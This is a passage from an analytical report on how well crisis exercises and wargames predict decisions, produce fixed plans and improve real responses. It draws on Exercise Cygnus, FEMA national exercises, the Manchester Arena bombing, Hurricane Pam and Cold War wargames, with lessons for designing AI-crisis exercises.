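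**Consistency across repeated runs** shows whether advice depends on who takes part. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to strike back at the rogue agents. This is not conclusive, because even if only 47% of such groups would want to, four in a row would do so about one time in 20. Ten out of ten would be much stronger evidence, since even a true share of 74% would produce that result only about one time in 20. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half with one description of the situation and half with another, and more if the results vary a lot. If the choice changes with the description, the wording is probably partly responsible.

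Combining these measures into one score would hide the most important difference between the two groups, which is that Group A notified everybody about an order it may have had no right to give. Observers should also hand in their grades for the first turn before the facilitator reveals the attacker, because knowing that a group was wrong makes it hard to judge its reasoning fairly.

A group could score well on every measure and still make bad decisions. An organiser can test for this by asking a few experienced crisis managers to watch the recordings and rank the groups without seeing the scores. If their rankings are unrelated to the scores, the criteria are missing something experienced managers care about.

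### Whether players choose as real decision-makers would

Good performance in an exercise is less informative if the same people would choose differently in a real crisis. Kesten Green's experiments come closest to testing this, because he compared role-players' decisions with those made by the parties to real conflicts.

Green used six conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, among them a nurses' strike over pay and a board's decision about buying steel plants. Each role-player, usually a student, read a description of one role and then of the situation. The group acted out the conflict, often for up to an hour, and matched its decision to one on a list. Other people with no special knowledge read the same material and predicted the decision without acting it out. Green also emailed the material to 558 game theorists, and 21 of them made predictions. The table shows the percentage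 of answers that matched the real decision.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided prediction | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Retail distribution deal | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel plant investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company's policy on a disputed drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
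| Nurses' strike | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **27** | **28** | **37** | **64** |

Role-players did better than unaided forecasters in all six conflicts and better than game theorists in five. This is encouraging for analysts who run exercises to gather insight, because people who act out a conflict apparently notice pressures that people who only think about it miss. But over a third of the role-plays ended differently from the real conflict, including ten of the 14 based on the artists' protest, so an analyst who runs a scenario only once could easily see the wrong outcome.

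Critics have questioned the choice of conflicts. Armstrong, whose experiments supplied most of the data for four of the six, admits that researchers who work with past events may pick ones that would surprise experts, which makes prediction look worse than it is. Green responded to a related worry, that his conflicts put game theorists at a disadvantage, by adding three of the kinds they prefer. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, reports that across eight conflicts role-players were right 62% of the time, game theorists 31% and unaided students 32%. Role-players still did better than students, but game theorists had lost their earlier lead over them.

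Another objection is that designing a role-play already requires knowledge of game theory, so the two methods are not really rivals. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about the debate, attributes this argument to Bolton. It matters for choosing between methods, but much less for judging whether players behave realistically. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that his critics' concerns did not threaten his conclusion. The results would still be more convincing from a team with no stake in role-play, since Green and Armstrong went on to publish together.

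A bigger problem for AI exercises is that Green's conflicts involved few parties. Armstrong expects role-play to work best with two parties, and his example with many is discouraging. Students at Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to predict American presidential nominees, and up to 1984 they got 13 of 18 right. From 1936, when opinion polls became available for comparison, the conventions were no more accurate than the polls, and each got eight of 12 right. An AI crisis could involve several governments, rival companies, a frightened public and the AI agents themselves. There is no record of a real rogue AI's decisions, so nobody can say how closely a person playing one resembles it.

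### Experts and novices as players

Junior analysts often play cabinet members in AI exercises, so it would help to know whether experienced people play differently. Green tested this on a small scale. Two of his 22 groups in the nurses' dispute were made up of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither group settled within an hour and a half, but both picked the real settlement when he asked what would have happened next. Sixteen of the other 20 groups also matched it. In the steel investment, giving the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial and planning roles to people good with numbers made no visible difference. Five of the eight groups cast this way were correct, compared with five of the nine others.

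Two expert groups are too few for a useful comparison. Armstrong cites a 1977 review in which Mandel concluded that political role-plays gave similar results with experts and novices, but he says the evidence on casting is limited. He advises recruiting people similar to the real decision-makers if that costs little, and somewhat similar people otherwise.

There is more evidence about experts who predict decisions without playing. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts from specialists in relevant fields, such as industrial relations experts for employment disputes. The specialists were right 32% of the time, compared with 29% for students and 28% for chance. Those with at least five years' experience did slightly worse than the rest. Audiences at the researchers' talks had expected experts to be right 45% of the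 time.

This should worry organisers who let one expert decide how Beijing or an AI company responds to the players' moves. Having someone play the role and negotiate would probably work better. The comparison may be a little unfair to experts, though, because Green and Armstrong used obscure or disguised conflicts. The experts in the study mostly could not know the people and institutions involved, as a China specialist advising on a Taiwan scenario would.

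The evidence on novices also covers only what people choose. Students may be adequate stand-ins when an analyst wants to know whether a committee under attack would rather strike back or negotiate. But they don't know which official can disconnect a data centre, whom to ring at night or what a department's lawyers will accept. They would score badly on notification and legal authority, and an analyst couldn't tell from their score whether the actual committee is better prepared.

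## Whether findings become changed plans

An observer at an AI exercise might note that nobody in the room knew who could order a private company to disconnect its data centre. That finding is useful whoever the players were, but the gap will remain unless someone with the power to close it acts. Auditors and a public inquiry have traced what happened to similar findings after large government exercises. Where they published counts, fewer than half of the findings had led to finished work.

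### One finding from start to finish

Participants usually raise a gap in the closing discussion, which the UK Government's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* calls a "hot debrief" because it takes place before people disperse. Somebody then writes the gap into the after-action report, and somebody else turns it into an action in the improvement plan, with an owner and a deadline. Finally, someone has to check that the fix works. Here is how careful and careless organisers might handle the data centre gap:

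| Stage | Careful version | Careless version |
|---|---|---|
| Closing discussion | "Three of us each thought another department could order it" | "There was some confusion about roles" |
| After-action report | No participant could name an official with the legal power to disconnect a private data centre | Departments could coordinate better |
| Improvement plan | Draft an emergency power and a procedure for using it | Consider options for clarifying responsibilities |
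| Owner | The energy ministry's chief lawyer | All departments |
| Deadline | 30 June | Ongoing |
| Check | Ring the duty official one night and ask for a practice order | The owner reports that the work is complete |

Readers of a careless report cannot reconstruct what went wrong, and the people responsible for acting on it can truthfully say they followed its recommendations. After a pandemic exercise in 2016, British officials used several phrases like those in such a report.

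The owner also needs the authority to make the change. The UK Government guidance warns that a lack of authority or senior interest can delay progress. Chambers and colleagues recommend planning the route to improvement as part of the exercise. An organiser could, for example, invite the chief lawyer to hear three officials contradict one another during the session instead of reading about it months later.

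### American national exercises

In 1998 the US Congress paid for a national terrorism exercise and insisted that senior officials take part, because they rarely participated fully in such exercises. The exercise became a series called Top Officials. More than 6,500 people took part in 2000, when the scenario included plague in Denver, and more than 10,000 in 2005.

The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's 2009 audit, *DHS Efforts To Address Lessons Learned*, found that until 2007 nobody had a process for tracking the weaknesses that exercises exposed or whether they were fixed. The final report on the 2005 exercise described agencies' problems and encouraged them to improve. Agencies made plans to correct their own faults, but problems involving several agencies stayed unresolved because no department could tell another what to do.

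The inspectors found that problems from the 2005 exercise, some of them already known before it, came up again in the response to Hurricane Katrina and in the 2007 exercise. Katrina struck only four months after the 2005 exercise, leaving little time for fixes. The agencies had two and a half years before the 2007 exercise, so the repeat failures there are stronger evidence that the findings had not led to fixes. An AI crisis would also involve several departments at once, so the most important findings from AI exercises are likely to be problems that no single department can fix.

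The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) set up a corrective action programme in 2007. Five years later, inspectors found that fewer than 40% of the corrective actions from national exercises were complete, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security Democrats' *FEMA National Level Exercises Lessons Not Realized* (2012). Some of the unfinished actions may not have been due yet, so the figure alone doesn't show how badly FEMA was doing. But the inspectors' own summary, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012), reports that FEMA had no clear guidance on tracking or prioritising actions, and recommends that the committee in charge meet regularly.

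The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, called in 2014 for regular reports on the status of corrective actions. In May 2020, GAO's *National Preparedness* found that FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of the disasters from 2017 to 2019 and had no formal way to track corrective actions. The Department of Homeland Security has since set up a continuous improvement programme, according to the policy news site Legis1.

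Outsiders can't easily tell whether the new programme works, because the government doesn't publish the results of national exercises (Congressional Research Service, *National Level Exercises*, 2024). The current exercise, which began in April 2026 and ends in 2027, deals with cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure (Congressional Research Service, *National Level Exercises*, 2026). Its findings would be useful to almost anyone who designs AI exercises.

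Some of this secrecy is justified, since a public list of unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker. But a government could publish how many findings it had and how many it has fixed without describing any of them.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of how the United Kingdom would cope with a flu pandemic. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise was built around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. This made it more elaborate than a tabletop exercise, but its findings still had to pass through the same kinds of reports and committees.

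Cygnus was good at exposing faults. Hospitals, social care and the services that handle deaths could not expand enough. Departments had planned separately, and participants relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

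The timeline below shows what happened next and comes mainly from *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, which Baroness Hallett chairs.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | Exercise Cygnus |
| February 2017 | A committee of ministers, chaired by the prime minister, discusses pandemic flu and asks for a programme of work. It never meets again |
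| March 2017 | Officials set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to run the programme |
| July 2017 | Public Health England, the agency that wrote the exercise report, finishes it |
| August 2017 | A senior official warns that the programme lacks resources |
| Early 2018 | The deadline for completing everything passes |
| November 2018 | The board meets, then does not meet again for a year |
| January 2020 | The board meets on 23 January, with Covid-19 already spreading in China |
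| June 2020 | Officials count eight of the 22 lessons as fully addressed |

Some of the most important ideas disappeared within six months. Hallett found that ministers meeting in February 2017 did not mention the conclusion that the country was unprepared, perhaps partly because the report would not be finished for another five months. They did agree that officials should consider whether asking people outside essential services to stay at home would slow the virus, how different kinds of pandemic might unfold, and more radical ways to control transmission. The board's work plan, written two months later, included none of these, an omission that comparing the plan with the minutes would have revealed.

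The board was also supposed to report to the committee of ministers, but the committee had stopped meeting, so nobody above the board was asking about its progress. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him that everything was in hand. The board's year without meetings began four months after he took office.

Officials blamed much of the delay on Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff from pandemic work. Northern Ireland paused its planning for extra health and social care capacity. Scotland's board did not meet for about seven months, and Wales seems to have waited for the UK board to update the national strategy. This defence is partly reasonable, because a no-deal exit, unlike a pandemic, had a date. One minister argued that Yellowhammer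 helped, since the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could move to the Covid-19 response. But Hallett concluded that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline even without Yellowhammer.

Many organisations that could have acted on the findings never saw them. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, the groups of public services that plan for emergencies, took part in Exercise Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body took legal action in 2020. It did not learn of Exercise Alice, a 2016 exercise about a different coronavirus, until 2022. Its chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning.

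The count of eight comes from an internal government table that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published. Officials judged that another six lessons were partly addressed and that work on the remaining eight was continuing. In November 2020, the Department of Health and Social Care told the public in *Annex A* (2020) that the government had accepted every recommendation and that "actions on all 22 recommendations have been taken forward". That can be true while 14 of the 22 remain unfinished, so a phrase like "taken forward" is useless as a measure of completion.

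Cygnus led to some changes that mattered. Officials drafted a pandemic flu bill that became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. They also reviewed research contracts held in reserve for a pandemic, and the government activated one to study how well its Covid-19 messages were working. These tasks had a definite product that a few officials could complete with little money. Expanding care home capacity needed money and the cooperation of thousands of organisations, and the government never finished planning for it.

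Hallett concluded that the UK would have been far better prepared if it had acted properly on past exercises. This is plausible for the exercises taken together, but completing all 22 Cygnus lessons would have left large gaps. An institution can fix everything an exercise found and still be unready for a crisis the exercise left out. Cygnus dealt only with flu, and because it started in the seventh week, players never had to try to stop an outbreak early. None of the exercises Hallett examined rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

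The Covid Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. Ministers accepted the three-month aim but warned that reports on the largest exercises might take up to 12 months, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The next test was Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise whose first three phases ended on 5 November 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025). The government promised the full report for winter 2026, about a year after those phases ended.

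### Fixed on paper

Counting finished actions can mislead because institutions decide for themselves what "finished" means. One Cygnus lesson was that "further work is required to consider" how hospitals would expand in the worst case. NHS England and the health department produced two briefing papers, senior advisers approved them, and officials marked the lesson complete. But in November 2019, staff were still writing the guidance that hospitals would use, and planned to publish it only when a pandemic came.

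It is hard to call the label dishonest, because the lesson was to consider the matter and officials did. The mistake was in how the lesson was worded. If it had been worded as "hospitals have no instructions for expanding in a severe pandemic", nobody could have closed it with a briefing paper.

Officials gave the same label to a lesson about staff absence, although they had paused work on sharing the resulting checklist with businesses. The table also contains the opposite error. Officials listed a lesson on antiviral drugs as ongoing because they keep those plans under permanent review, so it could never count as finished. Anyone judging whether Britain was ready has to read the notes beside each label.

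Auditors can also be too generous. In 2009, GAO recommended that FEMA establish procedures for documenting corrective actions from exercises for the most senior officials. It closed the recommendation as implemented after an update from FEMA in January 2012. That September, inspectors criticised FEMA for poor tracking of actions from its national exercises, and GAO was still criticising its tracking in 2020. The recommendations covered somewhat different exercises and events, so GAO may have been right to close the first, but implementing it evidently did not fix the wider tracking problem.

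Hallett thought that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves" in Britain, with officials using jargon to disguise unfinished tasks. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* (Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems from interviews with 23 Iranian health managers. They described excessive paperwork, missing corrective action plans, drills that leaders treated as a performance, and new managers who learned nothing from their predecessors. The interviews can't show how common each problem is, but the managers had run such exercises themselves, in a very different system from Britain's.

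The British guidance distinguishes a lesson, which is new knowledge, from an embedded lesson, which is a change that has become part of how people work. Most tracking tables record more than the lesson itself but don't show whether it has been embedded. To find that out, someone has to watch people use the new procedure.

### Exercises that confirm a decision

Sometimes plans stay the same because nobody wanted the exercise to change them. An organisation may hold one to reassure the public about a plan it has already adopted, or to make an earlier decision look well tested. An AI company that rehearses a shutdown procedure the day before announcing it to regulators has little time to fix any problems it finds.

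From outside, this can look the same as a genuine test of a nearly finished plan. Exercise Elsa in Manchester tried out a draft plan for distributing casualties, and testing drafts is one of the best uses of an exercise. The difference is whether a bad result could still have changed the decision, and an evaluator can look for evidence of that:

- The organisation had not yet signed the contract, passed the rule or scheduled the announcement.
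- Before the exercise, someone wrote down which results would make them change the plan.
- The after-action report includes findings that embarrass whoever paid for the exercise.
- The plan's text changed between the last draft before the exercise and the first one after it.

An organisation that passes none of these tests may still have trained its staff, but it shouldn't claim that the exercise tested its plan.

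Exercise Pegasus shows how hard it can be to judge whether findings changed a plan. In January 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that interim findings had gone into the draft of a new pandemic strategy (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March, replaced the 2011 strategy, which officials had failed to update after Cygnus. The new strategy came out before the full report on Pegasus and before the exercise's last phase, on recovery, which was planned for that summer. There is no sign that the government staged Pegasus to endorse the strategy. To see which parts Pegasus changed, outsiders would need the draft from before the exercise as well as the exercise's findings.

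### A university that changed its procedures

The most encouraging recent case of findings reaching plans comes from a single American university. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes about 16 months of work with the university's emergency planning team. The researchers simulated a graduation ceremony, using AI language models to play a crowd that eventually grew to 13,000 people, and examined how the crowd would move and communicate in an emergency. No people played roles, so this was not a tabletop exercise.

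The team did not promise to use the results and at first distrusted them, but the simulations came to shape the university's volunteer training, its evacuation plans for the ceremony and its infrastructure planning. Li and colleagues give three reasons for this. They began with scenarios whose results the team could check against reality, which built trust. They showed the team rough early versions, which prompted staff to explain unwritten details of people's roles. And they revised the simulation and the procedures together over five rounds, instead of delivering a finished report at the end.

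The arrangement also avoided several of the problems that kept the Cygnus lessons from being put into practice. The people who helped choose the problem were also responsible for the plan, so nobody had to persuade another department. Graduation gives the team a deadline every year, and the team already wrote an after-action report following each major event.

The evidence is limited because the researchers who judged the simulations useful had also built them, and they did not compare the university with a similar one. The team normally starts from last year's plan and improves it, so it might have made some of the changes without the simulations. A government preparing for an AI crisis would also have no annual event to practise on. The nearest equivalent for an AI company or a regulator is probably an incident response plan that staff review every year, and an exercise held a month before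 the review would have the best chance of changing the plan.

### What an AI exercise could count

Organisers of AI exercises could follow their findings with four simple measures:

| Measure | What counts | What should not count |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an owner | A named person with the power to act has accepted the job | "All departments", or a junior official who can only ask others |
| Share closed in six months | Someone other than the owner has seen the finished work | A briefing paper or a meeting, unless that was all the finding needed |
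| Share verified by a second exercise | People who missed the first exercise used the fix successfully | The original players remembering the right answer |
| Share that changed text or money | A plan, contract, law or budget line now reads differently because of the finding | New wording that would not alter what anyone does |

Suppose an exercise produces 12 findings. After six months, nine (75%) have an owner, five (42%) are closed, four (33%) have led to a changed text or budget, and two (17%) have passed a second exercise. The organiser should divide by all 12 findings each time, because dividing the last figure by only the five closed findings would give 40%, which looks much better than 17%.

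The organiser should also define "closed" before anyone starts work. Nearly four years after the Cygnus exercise, officials counted eight of its 22 lessons (36%) as fully addressed. Including the six that were partly addressed gives 64%, which is also accurate and is the figure a government under pressure will prefer.

A second exercise can be very small. To check the data centre procedure, an evaluator could ring the duty official at night, explain that this is a drill and time how long it takes to get a valid order. Fixes that depend on several organisations need a longer test, but it can be limited to the part of the scenario where the first group failed. The American inspectors also recommended checking completed actions in exercises or real events.

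Six months is long enough to write a procedure but too short to pass a law, so the organiser should count changed plans again after one year and after two years. A dated change to a plan is only partial evidence that the exercise caused it.

People who know that others are counting completed findings will also be tempted to write easy ones, such as "circulate an up-to-date contact list". To guard against this, participants can choose the three most important findings in the closing discussion, and the organiser can report on those separately. Institutions should also be free to reject a finding if they give a reason. The British government accepted all 22 Cygnus lessons and finished about a third of them. If it had openly rejected the lessons it was not going to act on, local councils would at least have known not to rely on them.

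Think tanks such as RAND can't assign work to a government department, but they can send each finding to the official best placed to act, record whether she replies and ask her six months later what she did. If nobody can identify which official should receive a finding, that is worth noting in the report.

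## Whether exercised organisations act better in real crises

A changed plan helps only if people use it in a crisis. Researchers seldom get to check whether they do, but they could in Manchester in 2017. On 22 May, two months after Exercises Elsa and Socrates, a suicide bomber attacked a crowd leaving the Manchester Arena. He killed 22 people, and another 116 needed hospital treatment. Hospitals had to share out the injured, as they had just practised doing for an invented attack on the city's airport.

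### The Manchester Arena bombing

Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff who had responded to three terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017. Of the 86 who replied, 79 had worked on the Manchester bombing. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The two groups were similar in age, job and experience. The researchers also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders by telephone.

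| Survey question | Had exercised | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Rating of own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Rating of the organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Rating of its communication with outsiders | 3.42 | 3.64 |
| Clear about their main role | 92% | 90% |
| Followed the major incident plan | 79% | 79% |
| Said the response had revealed limitations in plans | 86% | 64% |
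| Understood how the organisation would deal with them | 89% | 62% |

The survey had 18 measures of training, performance, communication and resources, and only people's ratings of their own training clearly differed. Staff who had taken part in exercises rated their training about 0.7 standard deviations higher than other staff did, a gap that chance would produce about once in a thousand comparisons. They did not rate their own performance much higher, and they were no more likely to have followed the plan. They knew more about the plan's faults, perhaps because the people hospitals send to exercises tend to be those who look after the plans.

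Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response, because the data are staff's own accounts of themselves and their employers. Nobody compared how quickly exercised and unexercised teams treated patients, or how many patients survived. Staff who felt that an exercise had helped them may also have been more willing to answer a survey about exercises.

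The similar ratings aren't good evidence that the exercises failed, either. Staff who had missed them worked that night beside colleagues who had attended, and one interviewee said some colleagues were glad to have someone there who knew what to do. Everyone also worked to the same plan. If an exercise improves a whole hospital, comparing staff who attended with those who didn't will show little difference.

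The interviews are more useful because they contain specific claims. On the night of the attack, the region followed its new casualty distribution plan, although it was still a draft. One interviewee said that managers would not have decided to use it without the confidence they gained from the Socrates exercise. Because of the plan, ambulance control did not have to call each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. Between the exercise and the attack, staff had also fixed small problems with the blood supply. Another interviewee had learned at an exercise to keep space in the operating theatres for head injuries, did so that night, and believed that this saved lives.

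An evaluator who wanted to know whether the exercises had saved lives could start by checking most of this against theatre logs, successive drafts of the plan and the dates of changes to blood procedures. Skryabina and colleagues do not report doing so.

The survey results are less encouraging for tabletop exercises. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, the real-time exercise, 24 said it had made a difference to their response. Only five of the 13 who had attended Elsa, the tabletop, said the same. Of the eight who had attended both, five credited Socrates and three credited Elsa. The numbers are very small, and most respondents had treated patients or done other hands-on work that night, whereas Elsa was mainly for commanders. The results are still relevant to AI exercises, most of which are more like Elsa than Socrates.

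Both exercises had also taken place very shortly before the real events. One staff member panicked for a couple of minutes after the bombing, then found the card listing their tasks and "fell into training mode". The staff member could not say whether this would have happened six months after the exercise. Organisers of AI exercises do not know whether their crisis will come in two months or ten years.

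### Good organisations exercise more

Skryabina and colleagues found only a few earlier studies of how exercises affected real responses, and judged them descriptive and lacking in rigour. *Emergency planning and management in health care*, a review of research needs, also concludes that too little is known about how effective exercises are, and that nobody had tried to compare organisations' after-action reports in a structured way on a large scale.

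A bigger study would have to address a rival explanation, that well-run organisations both hold more exercises and respond better to disasters. In an invented example, 40 hospitals each respond to a major incident, evaluators score them out of 10, and the exercises have no effect.

| | Had exercised | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run hospitals | 15 hospitals, average score 8 | 5 hospitals, average score 8 |
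| Badly run hospitals | 5 hospitals, average score 4 | 15 hospitals, average score 4 |
| **All hospitals** | **20 hospitals, average score 7** | **20 hospitals, average score 5** |

The exercised hospitals score two points higher only because more of them are well run. Comparing exercised and unexercised hospitals that are equally well run removes the gap. To do that, researchers would need a measure of how well run each hospital was before the exercise, such as inspection results or staffing levels, but these leave out much of what makes a hospital well run.

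Researchers could also compare performance on different tasks within the same organisation. Good management should help a hospital with everything it does in a crisis, whereas an exercise about distributing casualties should help mainly with that task. If exercised hospitals do better than unexercised ones only on the tasks they rehearsed, good management is a less likely explanation for the difference.

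After a terrorist attack that involves many hospitals, researchers could also compare those that had recently held an exercise with those that were about to. England's health service requires hospitals to hold a tabletop exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years, so at any moment some have just held one and others are nearly due. The comparison is useful because terrorists don't time attacks around these schedules and because even badly run hospitals are required to take part. Randomising the order in which hospitals exercise would be better still.

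### Hurricane Pam

Hurricane Katrina allows a rough comparison between tasks. Emergency planners had feared for years that a big hurricane would flood New Orleans. In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies spent a week working through a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the storm killed 67,000 people and left 200,000 to 300,000 needing evacuation after it had passed. Katrina struck 13 months later. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate investigators' report on the disaster, describes what happened in between.

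Planners normally write a plan and then test it. Louisiana's planners had only six weeks to prepare, so they used the exercise to write the plan. By early August, a contractor had turned the participants' notes into a 120-page draft. Under American doctrine, the event would count as a workshop rather than a tabletop exercise.

A follow-up session planned for September 2004 did not happen because FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel, although it eventually committed more than $1.5 million to the project. The transport session was not held until late July 2005. Its participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a hurricane made landfall, but estimated that transport planning was less than 10% done. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked enough qualified drivers.

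When Katrina arrived on 29 August, planning was much further along for some tasks than for others:

| Task | Planning before Katrina | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Screening rescued people for medical care | Planners had designed three staging areas and refined the idea days before landfall | Rescue crews took some people to two of the three |
| Moving rescued people to shelters | A draft transport plan reached FEMA two days before landfall, but no level of government had arranged the buses | Crews left many people on patches of dry ground for days |
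| Evacuating flooded hospitals | Participants had foreseen the problem but had no solution | On the morning of landfall, an official email noted that nobody had finished the planning |
| Distributing supplies | Participants in July 2005 called it complete | People on dry ground lacked food and water |

The first three rows are what one would expect if planning helped. The same agencies faced the same storm, so overall management quality can't explain the differences between tasks, but difficulty might. Choosing three sites for medical tents is easier than finding 1,200 people willing to drive buses into a disaster area, so the harder tasks may have been both slower to plan and more likely to fail. The last row shows that a plan its writers consider complete may still not reach the people who need it.

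The exercise left out a valuable task, evacuation before landfall. The organisers dropped it when FEMA found the original proposal too expensive. Witnesses told the Senate's investigators that other studies and plans already covered evacuation. At a hearing reported in Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Senator Collins blamed the cuts and said the states had originally wanted to simulate an evacuation from a worse storm that broke through the levees.

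Pam did affect what officials did. Michael Brown, FEMA's director at the time, later told investigators that the Pam book was "all over FEMA". An email from the time is better evidence. Before dawn on 28 August, the night manager of the federal coordination centre told her director that she and her colleagues had searched the Pam plan and found federal tasks that nobody had started. The exercise had helped them identify the missing work, but only a day before the storm.

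The investigators concluded that Pam improved the response and that finishing the work earlier would have improved it far more. The head of the contractor that ran the exercise said it saved lives. That may well be true, but she had an interest in saying so, and nobody knows how officials would have managed without it.

### Two Cold War games

Emergency exercises mostly prepare people who will carry out a response. An AI exercise for ministers or members of Congress is more like a strategic wargame because it is meant to influence the choices of a few powerful people. Wargamers often tell two stories, one in which leaders ignored a game's correct warning and one in which they heeded it, but the evidence for both is weaker than the stories suggest.

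The Pentagon ran the Sigma games in secret between 1962 and 1967 to explore American options in Vietnam. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the games repeatedly led to the conclusion that bombing North Vietnam would not win the war and would result in a costly quagmire, even when the scenario, rules and players changed. The United States began sustained bombing in early 1965.

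Several documents from 1964 show that the games were part of the argument. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked his boss, Dean Rusk, why they were considering air attacks on North Vietnam when a recent war game had shown that these would be ineffective. But Ball had other reasons for doubt. Harold Ford, who worked on Vietnam at the CIA in those years, notes in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that Ball had helped study the limited effects of Allied bombing on Germany. Ford also describes a March 1964 government report that concluded bombing wouldn't work. According to the journalist David Halberstam, the report gave Ball much of his material.

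Ford also quotes a memo that two CIA officers sent to their director after playing in the April 1964 game, warning that attacks on the North would be no cure-all. They seem to have had these doubts before the game rather than learned them from it. Ford says they wrote because they found much of the game unrealistic, and they complained of other players' "facile assumptions" about what bombing could achieve.

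The claim that President Johnson ignored the games appeared much later. In *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, Kempster (1985) reported on an account by the official who had run one of the games, and suggested that Johnson and other leaders might have avoided a tragedy by heeding that game. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and reached Johnson, so he may never have had the chance to ignore them.

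The documents support only the conclusion that the games gave the doubters another argument and that the doubters still lost. The lack of a record is not conclusive, because McNamara might have mentioned a game to Johnson without leaving one. Ford's verdict is not conclusive either. He described the April game's effect on military planning as "Apparently none", but he also said that he had no knowledge of it.

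Officials were also slow to discuss Ball's argument. He sent a long memo on Vietnam to Rusk, McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, on 5 October 1964. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, officials did not formally discuss it until 7 November, when it became one of several papers before a working group. Ball relied partly on the games, which Bundy and McNamara had already dismissed as flawed. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower.

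The second story is about Proud Prophet, a nuclear wargame the Pentagon held in 1983. Several hundred people played around the clock for 12 days, spread over seven weeks. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, secretly made the final American decisions through stand-ins. They followed existing strategy, and the game ended in a general nuclear war with half a billion dead. Paul Bracken, the game's chronicler, writes that many strategic concepts were thrown out immediately afterwards, including launch on warning (firing missiles before the enemy's have landed) and the early use of nuclear weapons.

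Frank Jones of the US Army War College explains in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* that little of this can be checked. The Pentagon has released the after-action report, but heavy redactions remove the findings and their implications for the real world. Accounts of what the game changed depend mainly on Bracken's book, a newspaper article and a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger. Bracken and Karber were in a position to know, but people tend to remember the projects they worked on as important.

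Bracken's claim is still plausible, because Weinberger had experienced the game's outcome himself and had the power to change policy, whereas Johnson did not play in Sigma. To confirm it, a historian would want a war plan or directive from before June 1983 that relied on launch on warning, a later one that did not, and a document connecting the change to the game. Without these, Proud Prophet is a good reason to invite the decision-maker to a game, but weak evidence that a game changed national policy.

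### Knowing the plan and knowing the people

The Manchester interviews suggest that an exercise might help by teaching people a procedure, such as how many patients each hospital takes, and by introducing them to the colleagues they will need. One interviewee remembered arriving on the night and recognising people from the Socrates exercise: "okay, we've done this. Let's get on." Another said the hospital was so large that many staff never see one another or know what the others do.

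Organisers should care whether exercises help more through written procedures or through participants getting to know each other. A hospital can teach a written procedure to new staff after the people who practised it have left. Working relationships are lost when people change jobs, and a regular lunch for the same people might build them for less money than an exercise.

However, a procedure is most useful when the crisis resembles the scenario. The Socrates exercise simulated 187 casualties, and the real bombing left 138 people dead or needing hospital treatment, so the plan fitted. *Emergency planning and management in health care* warns that exercises tend to rehearse events that planners have anticipated and that run to plan. In an unforeseen crisis, a commander may gain more from knowing someone who will answer the phone at night than from a procedure.

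After a real incident, an evaluator could try to separate the effect of knowing the procedure from the effect of having met counterparts in other organisations. They could compare staff who attended the exercise with new staff who have only read the plan. If the new staff do as well, meeting people added little. Phone records from the first hour would also show whether participants called people they had met or went through the switchboard.

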